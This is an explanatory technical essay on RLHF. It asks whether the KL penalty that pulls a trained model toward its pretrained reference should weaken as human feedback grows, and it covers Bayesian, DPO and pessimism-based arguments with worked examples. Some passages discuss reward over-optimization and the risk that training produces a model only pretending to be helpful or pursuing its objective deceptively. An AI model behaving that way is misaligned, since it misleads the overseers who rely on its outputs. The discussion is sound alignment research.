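# Should the pull toward a pretrained model weaken as human feedback accumulates?

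## What is the pull toward the pretrained model, and what would weakening it mean?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing, to make its answers more helpful or better suited to a task or style. The training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most implementations still had this penalty in 2026.

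The penalty pulls the model toward its starting point, and a developer has to decide how strong to make it. It seems reasonable to weaken the pull as feedback accumulates, staying near a model that already writes well when there are only a few hundred human judgements and following the judgements more closely when there are a few million. Whether that is right depends on what the pull is for and on what "weaken" and "accumulate" mean, since each word can describe quite different things a developer might do.

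### From human judgements to a trained model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a text gives the probability of the whole text. For any given prompt, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over answers, which the literature calls a policy and writes as π.

The usual training procedure goes back to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), in which Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI worked with a version of GPT-2. With small variations, the procedure runs as follows.

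1. Developers take a pretrained model, in most cases after some further training on example answers. They keep a frozen copy, the reference model, written π_ref.
2. They sample several answers to each prompt and ask people which is best. One judgement that one answer is better than another is a comparison, and n stands for the number of comparisons.
3. They fit a reward model to the comparisons. This is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer, so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the reward r.
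4. They train the policy to produce answers with high reward, minus the penalty for moving away from π_ref.

Ziegler and colleagues asked for choices between answers because people had trouble giving consistent scores on an absolute scale. That leaves the problem of turning choices into numbers. The common solution is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired contests. It supposes that every answer has a hidden quality r and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between them:

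P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

A gap of 0 gives A a 50% chance of being chosen, a gap of 1 gives it 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The formula uses only gaps, so the comparisons determine the size of the gaps but not the zero point of the scale. The fitted gap is large where labellers pick the same winner nearly every time and small where they disagree. Disagreement is common. On some of the four-way choices in the 2019 experiments, the researchers agreed with each other only about 60% of the time, while random guessing would give 25%.

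In the last step, the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Repeating this over a million or more answers can move the policy far from where it started.

### The price of distance

To penalise distance one has to measure it. The standard measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a single prompt is a sum over all possible answers y:

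KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

The divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric. Because it weights each answer by its probability under the new policy, it grows large when the policy puts real probability on answers the reference model would almost never give, and grows much less when the policy drops some of the reference model's answers. The divergence for a whole answer is the sum of the divergences at each token, so 10 nats is a larger change per token in a sentence than in an essay. In the 2019 experiments on the style of short passages, 10 nats over 24 tokens came to roughly 0.4 nats per token.

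Policy training then maximises

E[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where E[r] is the average reward of the policy's answers and β, the KL coefficient, is the price in reward of each nat of divergence. A larger β is a stronger pull. In practice developers subtract β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) from the reward of each sampled answer, which on average comes to the same thing.

This objective has an exact solution, and most of what follows leans on it. Write the objective for one prompt as a single sum and take −β outside:

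E[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) = −β Σ π(y) [ log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) − r(y)/β ]

The bracket equals the logarithm of π(y) divided by π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β). That last product is nearly a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Let Z be its sum over all answers, and let π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z be the proper distribution that results from dividing by it. Substituting gives

E[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π_opt)

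The policy has no influence on β log Z, and the remaining divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals π_opt. So the best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by exp(r/β), then rescales:

π_opt ∝ π_ref exp(r/β)

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, so the most probable answer scores lowest. At β = 1 the multipliers are 1, e and e², or about 1, 2.72 and 7.39. At β = 0.5 they are about 1, 7.39 and 54.6.

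| | Reward | Reference model | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| Answer B | 1 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Answer C | 2 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| Average reward | | 0.40 | 1.02 | 1.62 |
| KL divergence (nats) | | 0 | 0.34 | 1.21 |

At β = 1 the best answer, C, becomes much more likely, but the policy still produces the worst one more than a third of the time because the reference model assigned it such a high probability. Halving β removes most of that effect. The probability of the middling answer, B, rises at β = 1 and falls again when β is halved. As β approaches zero, the policy puts all its probability on C, at a divergence of 2.30 nats, and the reference model matters only in that it must have given C a nonzero probability.

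Each additional nat of divergence raises the average reward by less than the one before. The first 0.34 nats raise it by 0.62, and the next 0.88 nats raise it by 0.60. This pattern is general. At the optimum, the reward gained per additional nat is exactly β, and training stops there because further divergence would add less than β per nat. If β = 1 were the right weight on divergence, the model in the right-hand column would score 1.62 − 1.21 = 0.41, hardly better than the 0.40 of the untrained reference model.

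The same formula underlies direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that does without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the solution round. If the best policy for a reward is π_ref exp(r/β)/Z, then any policy is the best one for some reward, namely

r(y) = β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z

Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula cancels the unknown β log Z, which is the same for both answers to a prompt. The resulting formula describes people's choices in terms of the policy itself, so developers can fit the policy directly to the comparisons. The β is the same as before. If people prefer C to B with 88% probability, the two rewards differ by a fixed gap, and in DPO the two answers' log-ratios must differ by that gap divided by β. A smaller β therefore lets the same comparisons move the policy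 further from the reference model.

### Three ways to weaken the pull

The obvious way to weaken the pull is to lower β, and the table shows the effect. Another way is to set a KL budget, which lets training diverge from the pretrained model by up to K nats, and maximize reward within that limit. For a fixed reward model, the two methods are equivalent. In the example, a budget of 0.34 nats gives the same policy as β = 1, and a budget of 1.21 nats gives the same policy as β = 0.5.

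In practice, training runs seldom reach the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made the resulting models hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore set a target divergence and adjusted β during training, raising it when the policy was above the target and lowering it when the policy was below, by at most 2% per step. The target was 10 nats for cheerful text and 6 nats for vivid description. For summarisation they kept β constant, at 0.1 for one set of documents and 0.03 for another. Rafailov and colleagues later used both approaches when they compared DPO with ordinary reinforcement learning, varying β from 0.05 to 5 for DPO and the target divergence from 3 to 12 nats for reinforcement learning.

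The remaining way is to change the reference model. Lambert notes that this frozen copy is most often a model already trained to follow instructions, but it can also be a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning. Partway through training, a developer can replace it with a copy of the current policy, which is called a reference reset. The penalty then measures distance from that copy.

A developer who regularly resets the reference to the current policy steadily weakens the pull toward the pretrained model, even if β never changes. Suppose that training at β = 1 in the example reaches its optimum, that the developer makes this policy the new reference, and that training continues with the same rewards and the same β. The second optimum multiplies by exp(r) again, giving π_ref exp(2r), which is the β = 0.5 column of the table. The policy is now 1.21 nats from the original model, but the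 second-stage penalty measures only its distance from the new reference, which is 0.27 nats. After i such stages, the policy is the same as after a single stage with β/i.

That equality holds only when every stage runs to its optimum. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares resets experimentally with a fixed reference and β divided by the stage number. Resets did better, so the path a policy takes through training can matter as well as the optimum it is nominally trained toward.

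All of this takes the reward model's scale for granted, and it shouldn't. The optimum depends on r and β only through the ratio r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Rewards of 0, 2 and 4 at β = 1 give 0.09, 0.19 and 0.71, the right-hand column once more. (Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt changes nothing, because the constant disappears when the probabilities are rescaled.)

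*Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Barke, 2026) describes this effect in training on problems that a program can check. Developers sometimes give the model hints so that it succeeds more often. If the hints make every successful answer more frequent by the same factor, and nobody corrects for this, the reward part of each training step grows by that factor while the penalty stays the same. Changing the learning rate does not undo this, because it scales both parts equally. In a small simulation with factors above 1, the objective the researchers had specified peaked at around step 70 and then declined, while the inflated objective kept rising. Factors below 1 held training at a much lower reward. The simulated task was simple enough for exact calculation and does not show how large the effect would be in a full-size language model, but the algebra is the same for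 any task and any source of reward.

Human feedback can change the reward scale too. If a reward model is trained on few comparisons and its developers stop training early to avoid overfitting, it may well produce smaller reward gaps between answers than the labellers' consistency would justify. As comparisons accumulate, the gaps can widen. If β stays constant, the pull then weakens even though no one decided that it should. Ziegler and colleagues guarded against shifts of scale by adjusting each reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the reference model's answers. Without that adjustment, the same β produces a different pull.

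A budget in nats does not have this problem. If the rewards in the example double and K stays at 0.34, the policy does not change, and the corresponding β rises from 1 to 2. "Keep the pull constant" could therefore mean fixing either β or K. Fixing β lets a reward model with wider gaps move the policy further, while fixing K prevents this no matter how good the evidence behind those gaps has become.

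### Two ways for feedback to accumulate

In the simpler case, a developer collects a larger dataset and fits once. People compare more answers from the same model, and only n changes. The style experiments of Ziegler and colleagues worked this way. Policies trained on 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 human choices performed about equally well, and in a direct comparison on cheerful text, the 20,000-choice policy beat the 5,000-choice policy 52% of the time. But the researchers steered every policy to the same distance from the pretrained model, 10 nats. The result shows that more data did little at that distance, and leaves open whether the larger dataset would have made a greater distance worthwhile.

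In the other case, feedback comes in rounds. People compare the current policy's answers, the developer refits the reward model and trains the policy further, and then people compare the new policy's answers. For summarisation, Ziegler and colleagues did this almost continuously, refitting the reward model 19 times during a run on all the labels gathered so far. This was cumbersome because a bug in any part stopped the whole system, and they often noticed poor labelling too late. They recommended collecting labels in batches instead, with the reward model frozen while the policy trains.

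Each round of feedback raises n, the number of comparisons, and changes which answers people compare. A reward model learns from the answers people saw but must score the answers the policy now gives, and the match between the two is called coverage. A large dataset from the starting model can cover that model very well but cover a policy 10 nats away poorly, and more comparisons of the same kind will improve this only slowly. In the 2019 work, labellers preferred summaries from models trained with fresh comparisons to summaries from models trained on the same number of comparisons from the original model alone. Fresh comparisons made no difference on the style tasks.

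*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes the repeated improvement of chat models in commercial use. Its developers added each new batch of comparisons to the reward model's training data. Before a batch was added, the reward model predicted people's choices in it with about 55–60% accuracy on one type of chat data and 50–55% on another, compared with 50% for guessing. After the batch was added, accuracy on it rose, and accuracy on older batches held steady or improved slightly. The batches seem to have reflected rather different preferences. Ten rounds of 10,000 comparisons are therefore not interchangeable with one round of 100,000, but a rule that ties β to n alone would set the same β for both.

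When training happens in rounds, the developer also has to revisit the choice of reference model. By the start of the second round, the policy has already moved away from the original model, so the developer must either keep pulling it toward the original or use the current policy as the new reference.

### What the pull is for

Researchers have given several reasons for having the penalty at all, and three of them bear on whether it should shrink.

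The pull toward the pretrained model can serve as a statistical prior, a starting estimate of which answers are good when there are too few human comparisons to tell. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) similarly argues that training with a KL penalty is a form of Bayesian inference. The pull can also guard against errors in the reward model by keeping the policy among answers that the reward model scores reliably. This limits over-optimization, in which further training raises the reward model's score but lowers the true reward that the feedback was supposed to measure. Finally, the pull can preserve abilities that the comparisons don't cover. Ziegler and colleagues used it for a similar purpose in their style experiments, where labellers judged style and the penalty was meant to keep the text coherent and on topic.

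One coefficient sets the strength of the pull for all three purposes, but each purpose may require a different strength, and more feedback may change the required strength differently for each.

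## If the pretrained model is a Bayesian prior, should it fade as data arrive?

The simplest argument for weakening the pull comes from Bayesian statistics. A prior matters less as observations accumulate, and with enough of them it hardly matters at all. If the pretrained model is the prior and the human comparisons are the observations, then β should fall roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons.

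Training with a KL penalty is a form of Bayesian inference in which the reference model is the prior over answers. The n comparisons are not the evidence that updates this prior, so collecting more of them gives no reason to change β, although it makes the reward more accurate.

### Why priors usually fade

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer answer A to answer B. Before asking anyone, the developer guesses 50%, and holds that guess as firmly as if ten comparisons had already come in, split evenly. If A then wins k of n comparisons, the estimate becomes

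(5 + k) / (10 + n)

This is a weighted average of the guess and the observed win rate, in which the guess has a weight of 10/(10 + n). That weight is 10% after 90 comparisons and 1% after 990. If A wins 70% of the time throughout, the estimate is 68% after 90 comparisons and 69.8% after 990.

The same thing happens in general. Write θ for whatever is unknown and x₁ to xₙ for independent observations. Bayes' rule gives

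P(θ | x₁, …, xₙ) ∝ P(θ) · P(x₁ | θ) · … · P(xₙ | θ)

with one prior and n likelihood terms. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, writes a posterior over the tasks a language model might be facing in just this form, with one factor for each example in the prompt. Taking logarithms and dividing by n turns the right-hand side into

(1/n) Σ log P(xᵢ | θ) + (1/n) log P(θ)

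The first term is the average fit to the data, which stabilizes as n grows. The second is the prior's contribution per observation, which shrinks as 1/n. Training usually averages the loss over examples, so the weight on a penalty that represents a prior should also shrink as 1/n. For example, if a developer penalizes a model's parameters for moving away from their starting values, and a weight of 0.1 works well with 1,000 examples, this reasoning implies a weight of 0.01 with 10,000.

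Priors fade like this only under certain conditions. The prior has to give some probability to the neighbourhood of the truth, since no amount of data can raise a probability of zero. The data have to distinguish between the hypotheses. The number of unknowns has to stay small relative to the number of observations, and the observations have to be separate pieces of evidence, which a thousand repetitions of one question to one labeller are not. When all this holds and the model is reasonably smooth, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem applies: the posterior approaches a bell curve centred on the estimate that the data alone would give, with a width proportional to 1/√n, whatever the prior was. (If the assumed likelihood is wrong, the prior can still fade, but the posterior may then settle on the wrong value.)

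Human feedback on language models fits several of these conditions poorly. A reward model can have billions of parameters. If two reward functions agree on every answer people compared but differ elsewhere, they have the same likelihood, so the data never change the odds between them. A million comparisons of recipes may therefore provide very little information about legal advice. Even if the conditions did hold, we would still need to show that the reference model is a prior of this kind.

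### How the reference model becomes a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, first consider training without a KL penalty. The policy that maximises average reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or on several if they tie. They call this distribution collapse. It would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training tried every possible text. They list studies of translation, summarisation, story generation, dialogue and code in which reward maximisation made text less fluent and less varied. Some of that damage may instead have come from exploiting errors in the reward, since real rewards are imperfect.

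The KL penalty prevents collapse, and their derivation gives it a Bayesian meaning. Assume that no reward is above zero. (Where rewards have a maximum, subtracting it from all of them achieves this without changing the optimum.) Then exp(r(y)) lies between 0 and 1, and one can treat it as the probability that answer y is "good":

P(good | y) = exp(r(y))

Now draw an answer from the reference model and suppose that it turns out to be good. Bayes' rule gives the probability that it was y:

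P(y | good) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)) / P(good)

This is the optimal policy π_opt from the previous section at β = 1. The reference model's probabilities are the prior, exp(r) is the likelihood, and P(good) is the normalising constant Z.

Computing this posterior directly is usually infeasible because it requires summing over every possible text. Statisticians instead use variational inference, which searches the distributions a model can represent for the one closest to the posterior. Training with a KL penalty is a search of this kind. As the previous section showed, its objective at β = 1 equals log Z − KL(π‖π_opt), so raising the objective brings the model closer to the posterior.

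In the three-answer example from the previous section, the rewards were 0, 1 and 2, so subtracting 2 gives −2, −1 and 0. The probabilities of being good are then 0.14 for A, 0.37 for B and 1 for C. The reference model produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If we draw answers from it and keep each one with its probability of being good, we keep about 27% of them. The shares of A, B and C among those kept are 0.35, 0.27 and 0.37, the same as in the trained optimum at β = 1. For any other β, r/β replaces r. Halving β makes the test stricter, so that A is kept 2% of the time and B 14%, and the shares become 0.09, 0.19 and 0.71.

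So β determines how strict the test is, but the derivation doesn't supply its value. Korbak and colleagues set β to 1, noting that one can absorb any other value into the reward, and acknowledge that the Bayesian view offers limited guidance on choosing such settings.

Researchers still use the equivalence, in some cases without training the model. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) applies it to models that developers can use only through an interface, without access to the parameters. The prior is the frozen model's distribution over trajectories, which are complete runs through a task such as shopping on a simulated website. The evidence is that the trajectory is optimal. The method runs several trajectories in parallel, and a smaller model, fitted to trial runs, estimates how well each is likely to turn out. At certain steps, the method drops the trajectories with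 low estimates and copies those with high ones. In three simulated environments, this beat prompting, and with enough computation it also beat reinforcement learning baselines that need full access to a model's parameters.

The data in this method can grow through more trial runs or more parallel trajectories, but neither changes the target, π_ref exp(r/β). More trial runs improve the estimates of the prospects. If those estimates are exact, adding trajectories brings the sample ever closer to the target. Hwang and colleagues set β to 1 while fitting the smaller model and adjusted the strength afterwards.

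### What more comparisons change

In Korbak and colleagues' derivation, the unknown is the answer. The only evidence is that the answer is good, which contributes one factor, exp(r/β), to the posterior. Fan's paper has both a posterior over tasks, which gains a factor with every example, and a posterior over answers, which has one factor however many comparisons were used to estimate r. Fan calls that one factor a pseudo-likelihood.

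Developers use the comparisons earlier, when they fit the reward model. Suppose people truly prefer A to B 70% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward gap is then log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. At β = 1, training multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(0.85), or about 2.33, a factor called the tilt here. The table is for the developer whose initial guess of 50% counted as much as ten comparisons.

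| Comparisons of A and B | Weight of the initial guess | Estimated win rate of A | Reward gap | Tilt toward A at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 50% | 60% | 0.41 | 1.50 |
| 90 | 10% | 68% | 0.75 | 2.13 |
| 990 | 1% | 69.8% | 0.84 | 2.31 |
| Unlimited | 0% | 70% | 0.85 | 2.33 |

The prior that fades here is the developer's prior about the win rate, and it fades at the rate the ordinary argument predicts. As it fades, the tilt rises and levels off at 2.33. More data also narrow the range of plausible gaps. From the data alone, a 95% interval for the gap runs from about 0.42 to 1.27 after 100 comparisons, which corresponds to tilts of 1.5 to 3.6. After 10,000 comparisons, the interval runs from 0.80 to 0.89, which corresponds to tilts of 2.2 to 2.4.

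The prior over answers doesn't change as comparisons accumulate. If the reference model gives B ten times as often as A, and unlimited comparisons show a 70% preference for A, the trained optimum at β = 1 still gives B 4.3 times as often as A. That is 81% of the time when these are the only two answers. Anyone who finds this unacceptable has a reason to lower β, but the same reason applied at n = 100.

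Lowering β has the same effect as a stronger human preference, which more data cannot do if the preference stays the same. At β = 0.1, a 70% preference for A over B gives a tilt of about 4,800. At β = 1, people would have to choose A in all but one of every 4,800 comparisons to produce the same tilt. The DPO experiments described earlier tried values of β from 5 down to 0.05, which give tilts from 1.18 to about 23 million for a 70% preference.

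*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn et al., 2023) describes β as setting the size of the update. A strong penalty gives a modest update, and no penalty gives an infinite one, as if the observation were certain. At β = 1/2, the factor exp(r/β) equals exp(r) · exp(r), which is what Bayes' rule would give if two independent tests had both found the answer good. At β = 1/n, it corresponds to n such tests. The 1/n rule therefore treats every comparison as another independent test of the same answer, whereas fitting a reward model to 100 comparisons instead of 10 gives a better estimate of r, the evidence from a single test.

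They also suggest giving β = 1 a definite meaning by asking people for the probability that an output has some property and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward. Training at β = 1 would then aim at the reference distribution conditioned on that property. At a minimum, they recommend bounding the reward. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the training target can change the relative odds of two answers by a factor of at most exp(R/β).

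*Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) supports the same separation between learning a target and choosing it. It analyses how many samples a learner needs to find a near-optimal policy when β is given. The learner knows the rewards and samples each action to find out where it leads. These samples are not human comparisons, but the objective has the same form. A policy's shortfall equals β times its KL divergence from the optimal policy. The worst-case shortfall first falls as one over the square root of the number of samples, then as one over the number itself once estimation errors are smaller than β. In simulations with four values of β and between 100 and 30 million samples of each action, the shortfall stayed within a factor of 3.6 of the predicted curve. As the data increased, the learner kept approaching the same regularised optimum.

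Liu also covers the case where β does have to shrink, which arises when someone wants the policy with the highest reward and uses the penalty only as a way to find it. The penalised optimum differs from that policy by an amount proportional to β, so they need a β proportional to the error they will tolerate, and they lose the faster rate. Whether β should fall with n thus depends on whether the goal is the penalised optimum or the unpenalised one.

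### What would make the 1/n rule apply

One can build a model in which a prior over answers does receive n factors. It assumes that a question has exactly one correct answer and that the reference model's probabilities express how likely each candidate is to be it. It also assumes that labellers judge independently, each picking the correct answer over an incorrect one 70% of the time. If seven out of ten prefer A to B, the three dissenters cancel three of the seven, and the remaining four multiply the odds that A rather than B is correct by (7/3)⁴, or about 30. If 70 out of 100 prefer A, the multiplier is (7/3)⁴⁰, in the hundreds of trillions. When the reward is the average log-likelihood per judgement, the posterior is exactly the usual optimum at β = 1/n.

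That model may be sensible for a sum or a historical date. It fails if the 30% who chose B simply have different taste, or if the 70% who chose A all made the same mistake. The Bradley-Terry fit gives the same gap of 0.85 in all of these cases. Korbak and colleagues cite two RLHF projects in which annotators agreed 68% and 72% of the time, but those rates don't show how much of the disagreement was error. A developer who divides β by the number of comparisons is in effect assuming that disagreement is noise around a single right answer.

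A more widely applicable route is to put the prior on the reward function. The posterior is then

P(r | comparisons) ∝ P(r) · Π P(winner preferred to loser | r)

with one factor per comparison, and the prior's share falls as 1/n under the conditions set out above. The table was a small example. There the prior was a plain guess of 50%, and to bring in the pretrained model a developer has to decide what it implies about quality. One possibility is that likely answers tend to be better ones, so that c log π_ref(y), for some positive constant c, is a reasonable first guess at the reward of y. Suppose that this guess counts for as much as m comparisons, that each answer's reward also has an estimate r̂ from n comparisons, and that the developer averages the two accordingly. Maximising the average reward is then the same as maximising

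E[r̂(y)] + (cm/n) E[log π_ref(y)]

This argument gives a pull toward the pretrained model that fades as 1/n, but that pull is only one of the two terms in a KL penalty. The full penalty, −β KL(π‖π_ref), equals β E[log π_ref] plus β times the entropy of the policy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. The first term, which fades, discourages answers that have low probability under the pretrained model. The second term prevents collapse, but the argument contains no source for it and no reason for it to shrink. The assumption about quality is also open to doubt, because in the three-answer example the most probable answer had the lowest reward.

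The prior could also be over the model's parameters, with pretraining treated as earlier evidence about them. Uncertainty about the reward can also justify extra caution, if developers lower the scores of answers when those scores are based on little data. In all these versions, the quantity that shrinks as feedback accumulates is uncertainty about what people want, and developers must specify a prior that the standard penalty does not contain.

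The pull toward the reference model doesn't fade in DPO either, even though DPO fits the policy directly to the comparisons and its loss has one term for each. β appears in every term, and there is no separate prior term for the data to outweigh. As comparisons of A and B accumulate, the difference between the two answers' log-ratios converges on 0.85/β. A larger dataset makes the policy approach that value more reliably, but doesn't move the value further from the reference model.

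### If the feedback were perfect

If the reward is exactly right and no uncertainty about it remains, the statistical case for caution disappears. The dispute is then whether there is any other reason to keep β above zero.

Setting β to zero differs slightly from letting it approach zero when several answers tie for the highest reward. A policy trained with no penalty may divide its probability among the tied answers in any way, including putting it all on one. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy instead keeps the reference model's proportions among them. If B and C in the example were both perfect and A were not, this policy would choose B two-thirds of the time and C one-third, because the reference model gave them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. Korbak and colleagues describe a case of this kind, a dialogue system that must never swear but may otherwise behave as before. Its target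 is the reference distribution with every text that contains a curse word removed. Pass-or-fail feedback can therefore preserve most of the prior even as β approaches zero, while a finely graded reward with no ties leaves only one answer.

Critics of the Bayesian reading see nothing wrong with that. They think a model should give the answer that is best according to its current estimates, and choosing at random is seldom best. In their view, training is meant to make the model collapse onto the best answer, though collapse onto a bad answer is harmful and early collapse can stop the model from learning. If developers want ten different drafts, they should reward variety, for instance by giving a draft less reward the more it resembles earlier ones. They see staying near the distribution of web text as a stopgap until someone specifies the real goal. These critics still value the penalty during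 training, because it keeps the model exploring and allows time to update the reward model as the policy changes.

An example shows where this argument is strong. Suppose 70% of readers like only style A, 30% like only style B, and the reference model produces both equally often. At β = 1 the trained model uses A 70% of the time, so a reader who receives one text gets the preferred style with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. A model that always uses A satisfies 70% of readers. If each reader receives two texts and needs to like only one, independent draws at β = 1 satisfy 79%, while always using A still satisfies 70%. A model that deliberately writes one text in each style satisfies everyone. The randomness that the penalty preserves therefore helps when readers receive two texts, but a reward defined on pairs of texts does better.

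Korbak and colleagues give two reasons for wanting a full distribution even where a single output seems enough, as in translation. One is that the spread of a model's probabilities indicates its uncertainty, and they cite evidence that these estimates are fairly well calibrated in larger models. The other is that the single most probable output is often poor, and methods that draw many samples and compare them do better. A critic could answer that developers should reward calibration as well, but that would need different feedback. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, notes that the standard objective doesn't reward uncertainty estimates that track a model's actual error rate, and that changing this may require judgements of a whole distribution of responses. Collecting more comparisons between pairs of answers doesn't supply such judgements.

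The opposing position is that the original distribution has value of its own. Hubinger and colleagues treat a pretrained model as a predictor of what text would appear in the world under given circumstances. They argue that the safest way to use such a predictor is to condition it on circumstances in which the predicted text is useful and comes from a trustworthy source. Their RLHF conditioning hypothesis is that human-feedback training does this too, so that the trained model predicts as the original did but under a condition selected by the reward. The alternative is that training produces an agent that pursues reward. If the hypothesis is right, developers could examine the model by asking what it is predicting, and make it safer by choosing a better condition. If training instead produces an agent, changing the condition would give no assurance, since the agent might go on pursuing its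 objective, perhaps deceptively.

From this standpoint, a KL penalty helps because it steers training toward a conditional of the original distribution. Hubinger and colleagues add that many useful conditions make sense only up to a point. A developer may want text from a world with somewhat more of some property than ours, but maximizing that property would select for whatever makes the judge most confident. This second argument is much weaker with perfect feedback, because a perfect reward would already penalize an excess of the property. The first argument still holds if developers want accurate prediction under a condition, because distorting the original distribution beyond that condition is a loss even when every reward is correct.

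Hubinger and colleagues call the hypothesis that trained models are conditionals plausible but unproven, and they describe two ways it could fail. A predictor of human text needs some machinery for predicting how people pursue goals, and training might repurpose that machinery to choose the model's own outputs. Alternatively, the right condition might be so complicated that training finds a simple goal-seeking agent more easily. They also point to evidence that real training departs from the Bayesian optimum. Models trained by reinforcement learning often settle on one high-reward way of answering and stop exploring others that may be just as good, whereas the exact posterior would keep equally rewarded answers in their original proportions. They attribute this to how training on approval penalises text that people reject. A narrow model can easily avoid producing such text, whereas pretraining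 encourages breadth by penalising a model for giving low probability to anything people write.

The thesis rejects the premise and defends the pull, arguing that developers will never be certain they have the right reward. It also argues that human text carries a lot of implicit information about human preferences, so staying near it should make a model easier to understand and less likely to act in ways people would find unthinkable. This may well be true, but it is a reason to guard against mistakes in the reward, and it doesn't settle what to do if there were none.

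Even perfect feedback about answers can leave open what produced them. Hubinger and colleagues observe that a reward for helpfulness fits two models equally well: one that predicts a helpful AI and one that predicts an AI pretending to be helpful. Where the two would write the same text, no comparison can distinguish them, so the pretrained model's relative weights on the two explanations would stay the same however many comparisons were collected. Of the conditions for a prior to fade, the one that fails most plainly is that the data must be able to distinguish the explanations.

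The two positions recommend different values of β, but neither ties β to the number of comparisons. People who regard the pull as a shortcut would drop it once the reward was good enough to maximise on its own, and more data of the same kind might never make it that good. Those who want a conditional distribution would choose β to match the meaning of the reward, setting it to 1 if the reward is a log-probability, and would keep that value however many comparisons they had.

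## How fast can the pull shrink if scarce data is the only source of error?

A reward model fitted to a few hundred comparisons scores some answers too high by chance, and training then moves the policy toward those answers. The pull toward the reference model limits the damage. As comparisons accumulate, these errors shrink, so it seems the pull could shrink too.

If people's judgements are right on average and follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and some setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces the true reward, then the reward model's only error is estimation error, which shrinks with more comparisons of the same kind. β can then fall as 1/√n, provided that the penalty grows in step with the uncertainty about the reward. The KL penalty does not, and for any n there are problems in which a KL penalty with β below 1/(2 log n) leads to severe over-optimization.

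### Distrusting rewards that few data support

Suppose raters score answers directly, and one answer averages 0.7 over 1,000 ratings while another averages 0.9 over two. A cautious learner subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each average. If the margin is one over the square root of the number of ratings, the scores become 0.67 and 0.19, and the learner chooses the answer with 1,000 ratings. Theorists call this pessimism, which means judging each option by roughly the lowest value that is plausible given the data. A pessimistic learner can match any option that the data cover well, even if coverage of the other options is poor. Without pessimism, the usual guarantees require data that cover every option the learner might choose.

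Counting ratings doesn't work for language models, because a long answer almost never appears twice. Theorists instead compare the policy with the model that wrote the answers people judged, which is taken here to be the reference model. The coverage coefficient of a policy π is

C(π) = Σ π(y) · π(y)/π_ref(y)

This is the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, averaged over the policy's own answers. It equals 1 for the reference model and grows as the policy concentrates on answers that the reference model rarely gives. In the earlier three-answer example, with reference probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, it is 1.94 for the optimum at β = 1, 5.31 for the optimum at β = 0.5, and 10 for a policy that always gives the best answer.

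The coefficient limits how much worse the reward errors can get as the policy moves. Let e(y) be the error in the fitted reward of answer y, and let ε be the root-mean-square error over the reference model's answers. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

Σ π(y) |e(y)| ≤ √C(π) · ε

A policy with a coefficient of 10 can therefore have an average error of up to 3.2ε, which it reaches when all of the error falls on the one answer the policy gives. Under the assumptions above, ε² shrinks as 1/n.

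### From uncertainty to a schedule

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) bases a training method on this inequality. The method replaces the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which equals (C(π) − 1)/2, so it effectively penalises the coverage coefficient C(π). In simplified form, the trained policy π̂ maximises E[r̂] − βC(π), where r̂ is the fitted reward.

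Now compare π̂ with any policy π* that a developer might hope to match, and write C for C(π*). The fitted reward may undervalue π*, by at most ε√C. The penalty also counts against π*, by βC, and would do so even if every reward were right. Finally, the fitted reward may overvalue π̂, by at most ε√C(π̂). But π̂ has already paid a penalty of βC(π̂), and the difference ε√C(π̂) − βC(π̂) can never exceed ε²/(4β), however far π̂ has moved. Adding these up and using the fact that ε² shrinks as 1/n gives the form of their bound on how far π̂ falls short of π* in true reward:

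shortfall ≲ √(sC/n) + βC + s/(βn)

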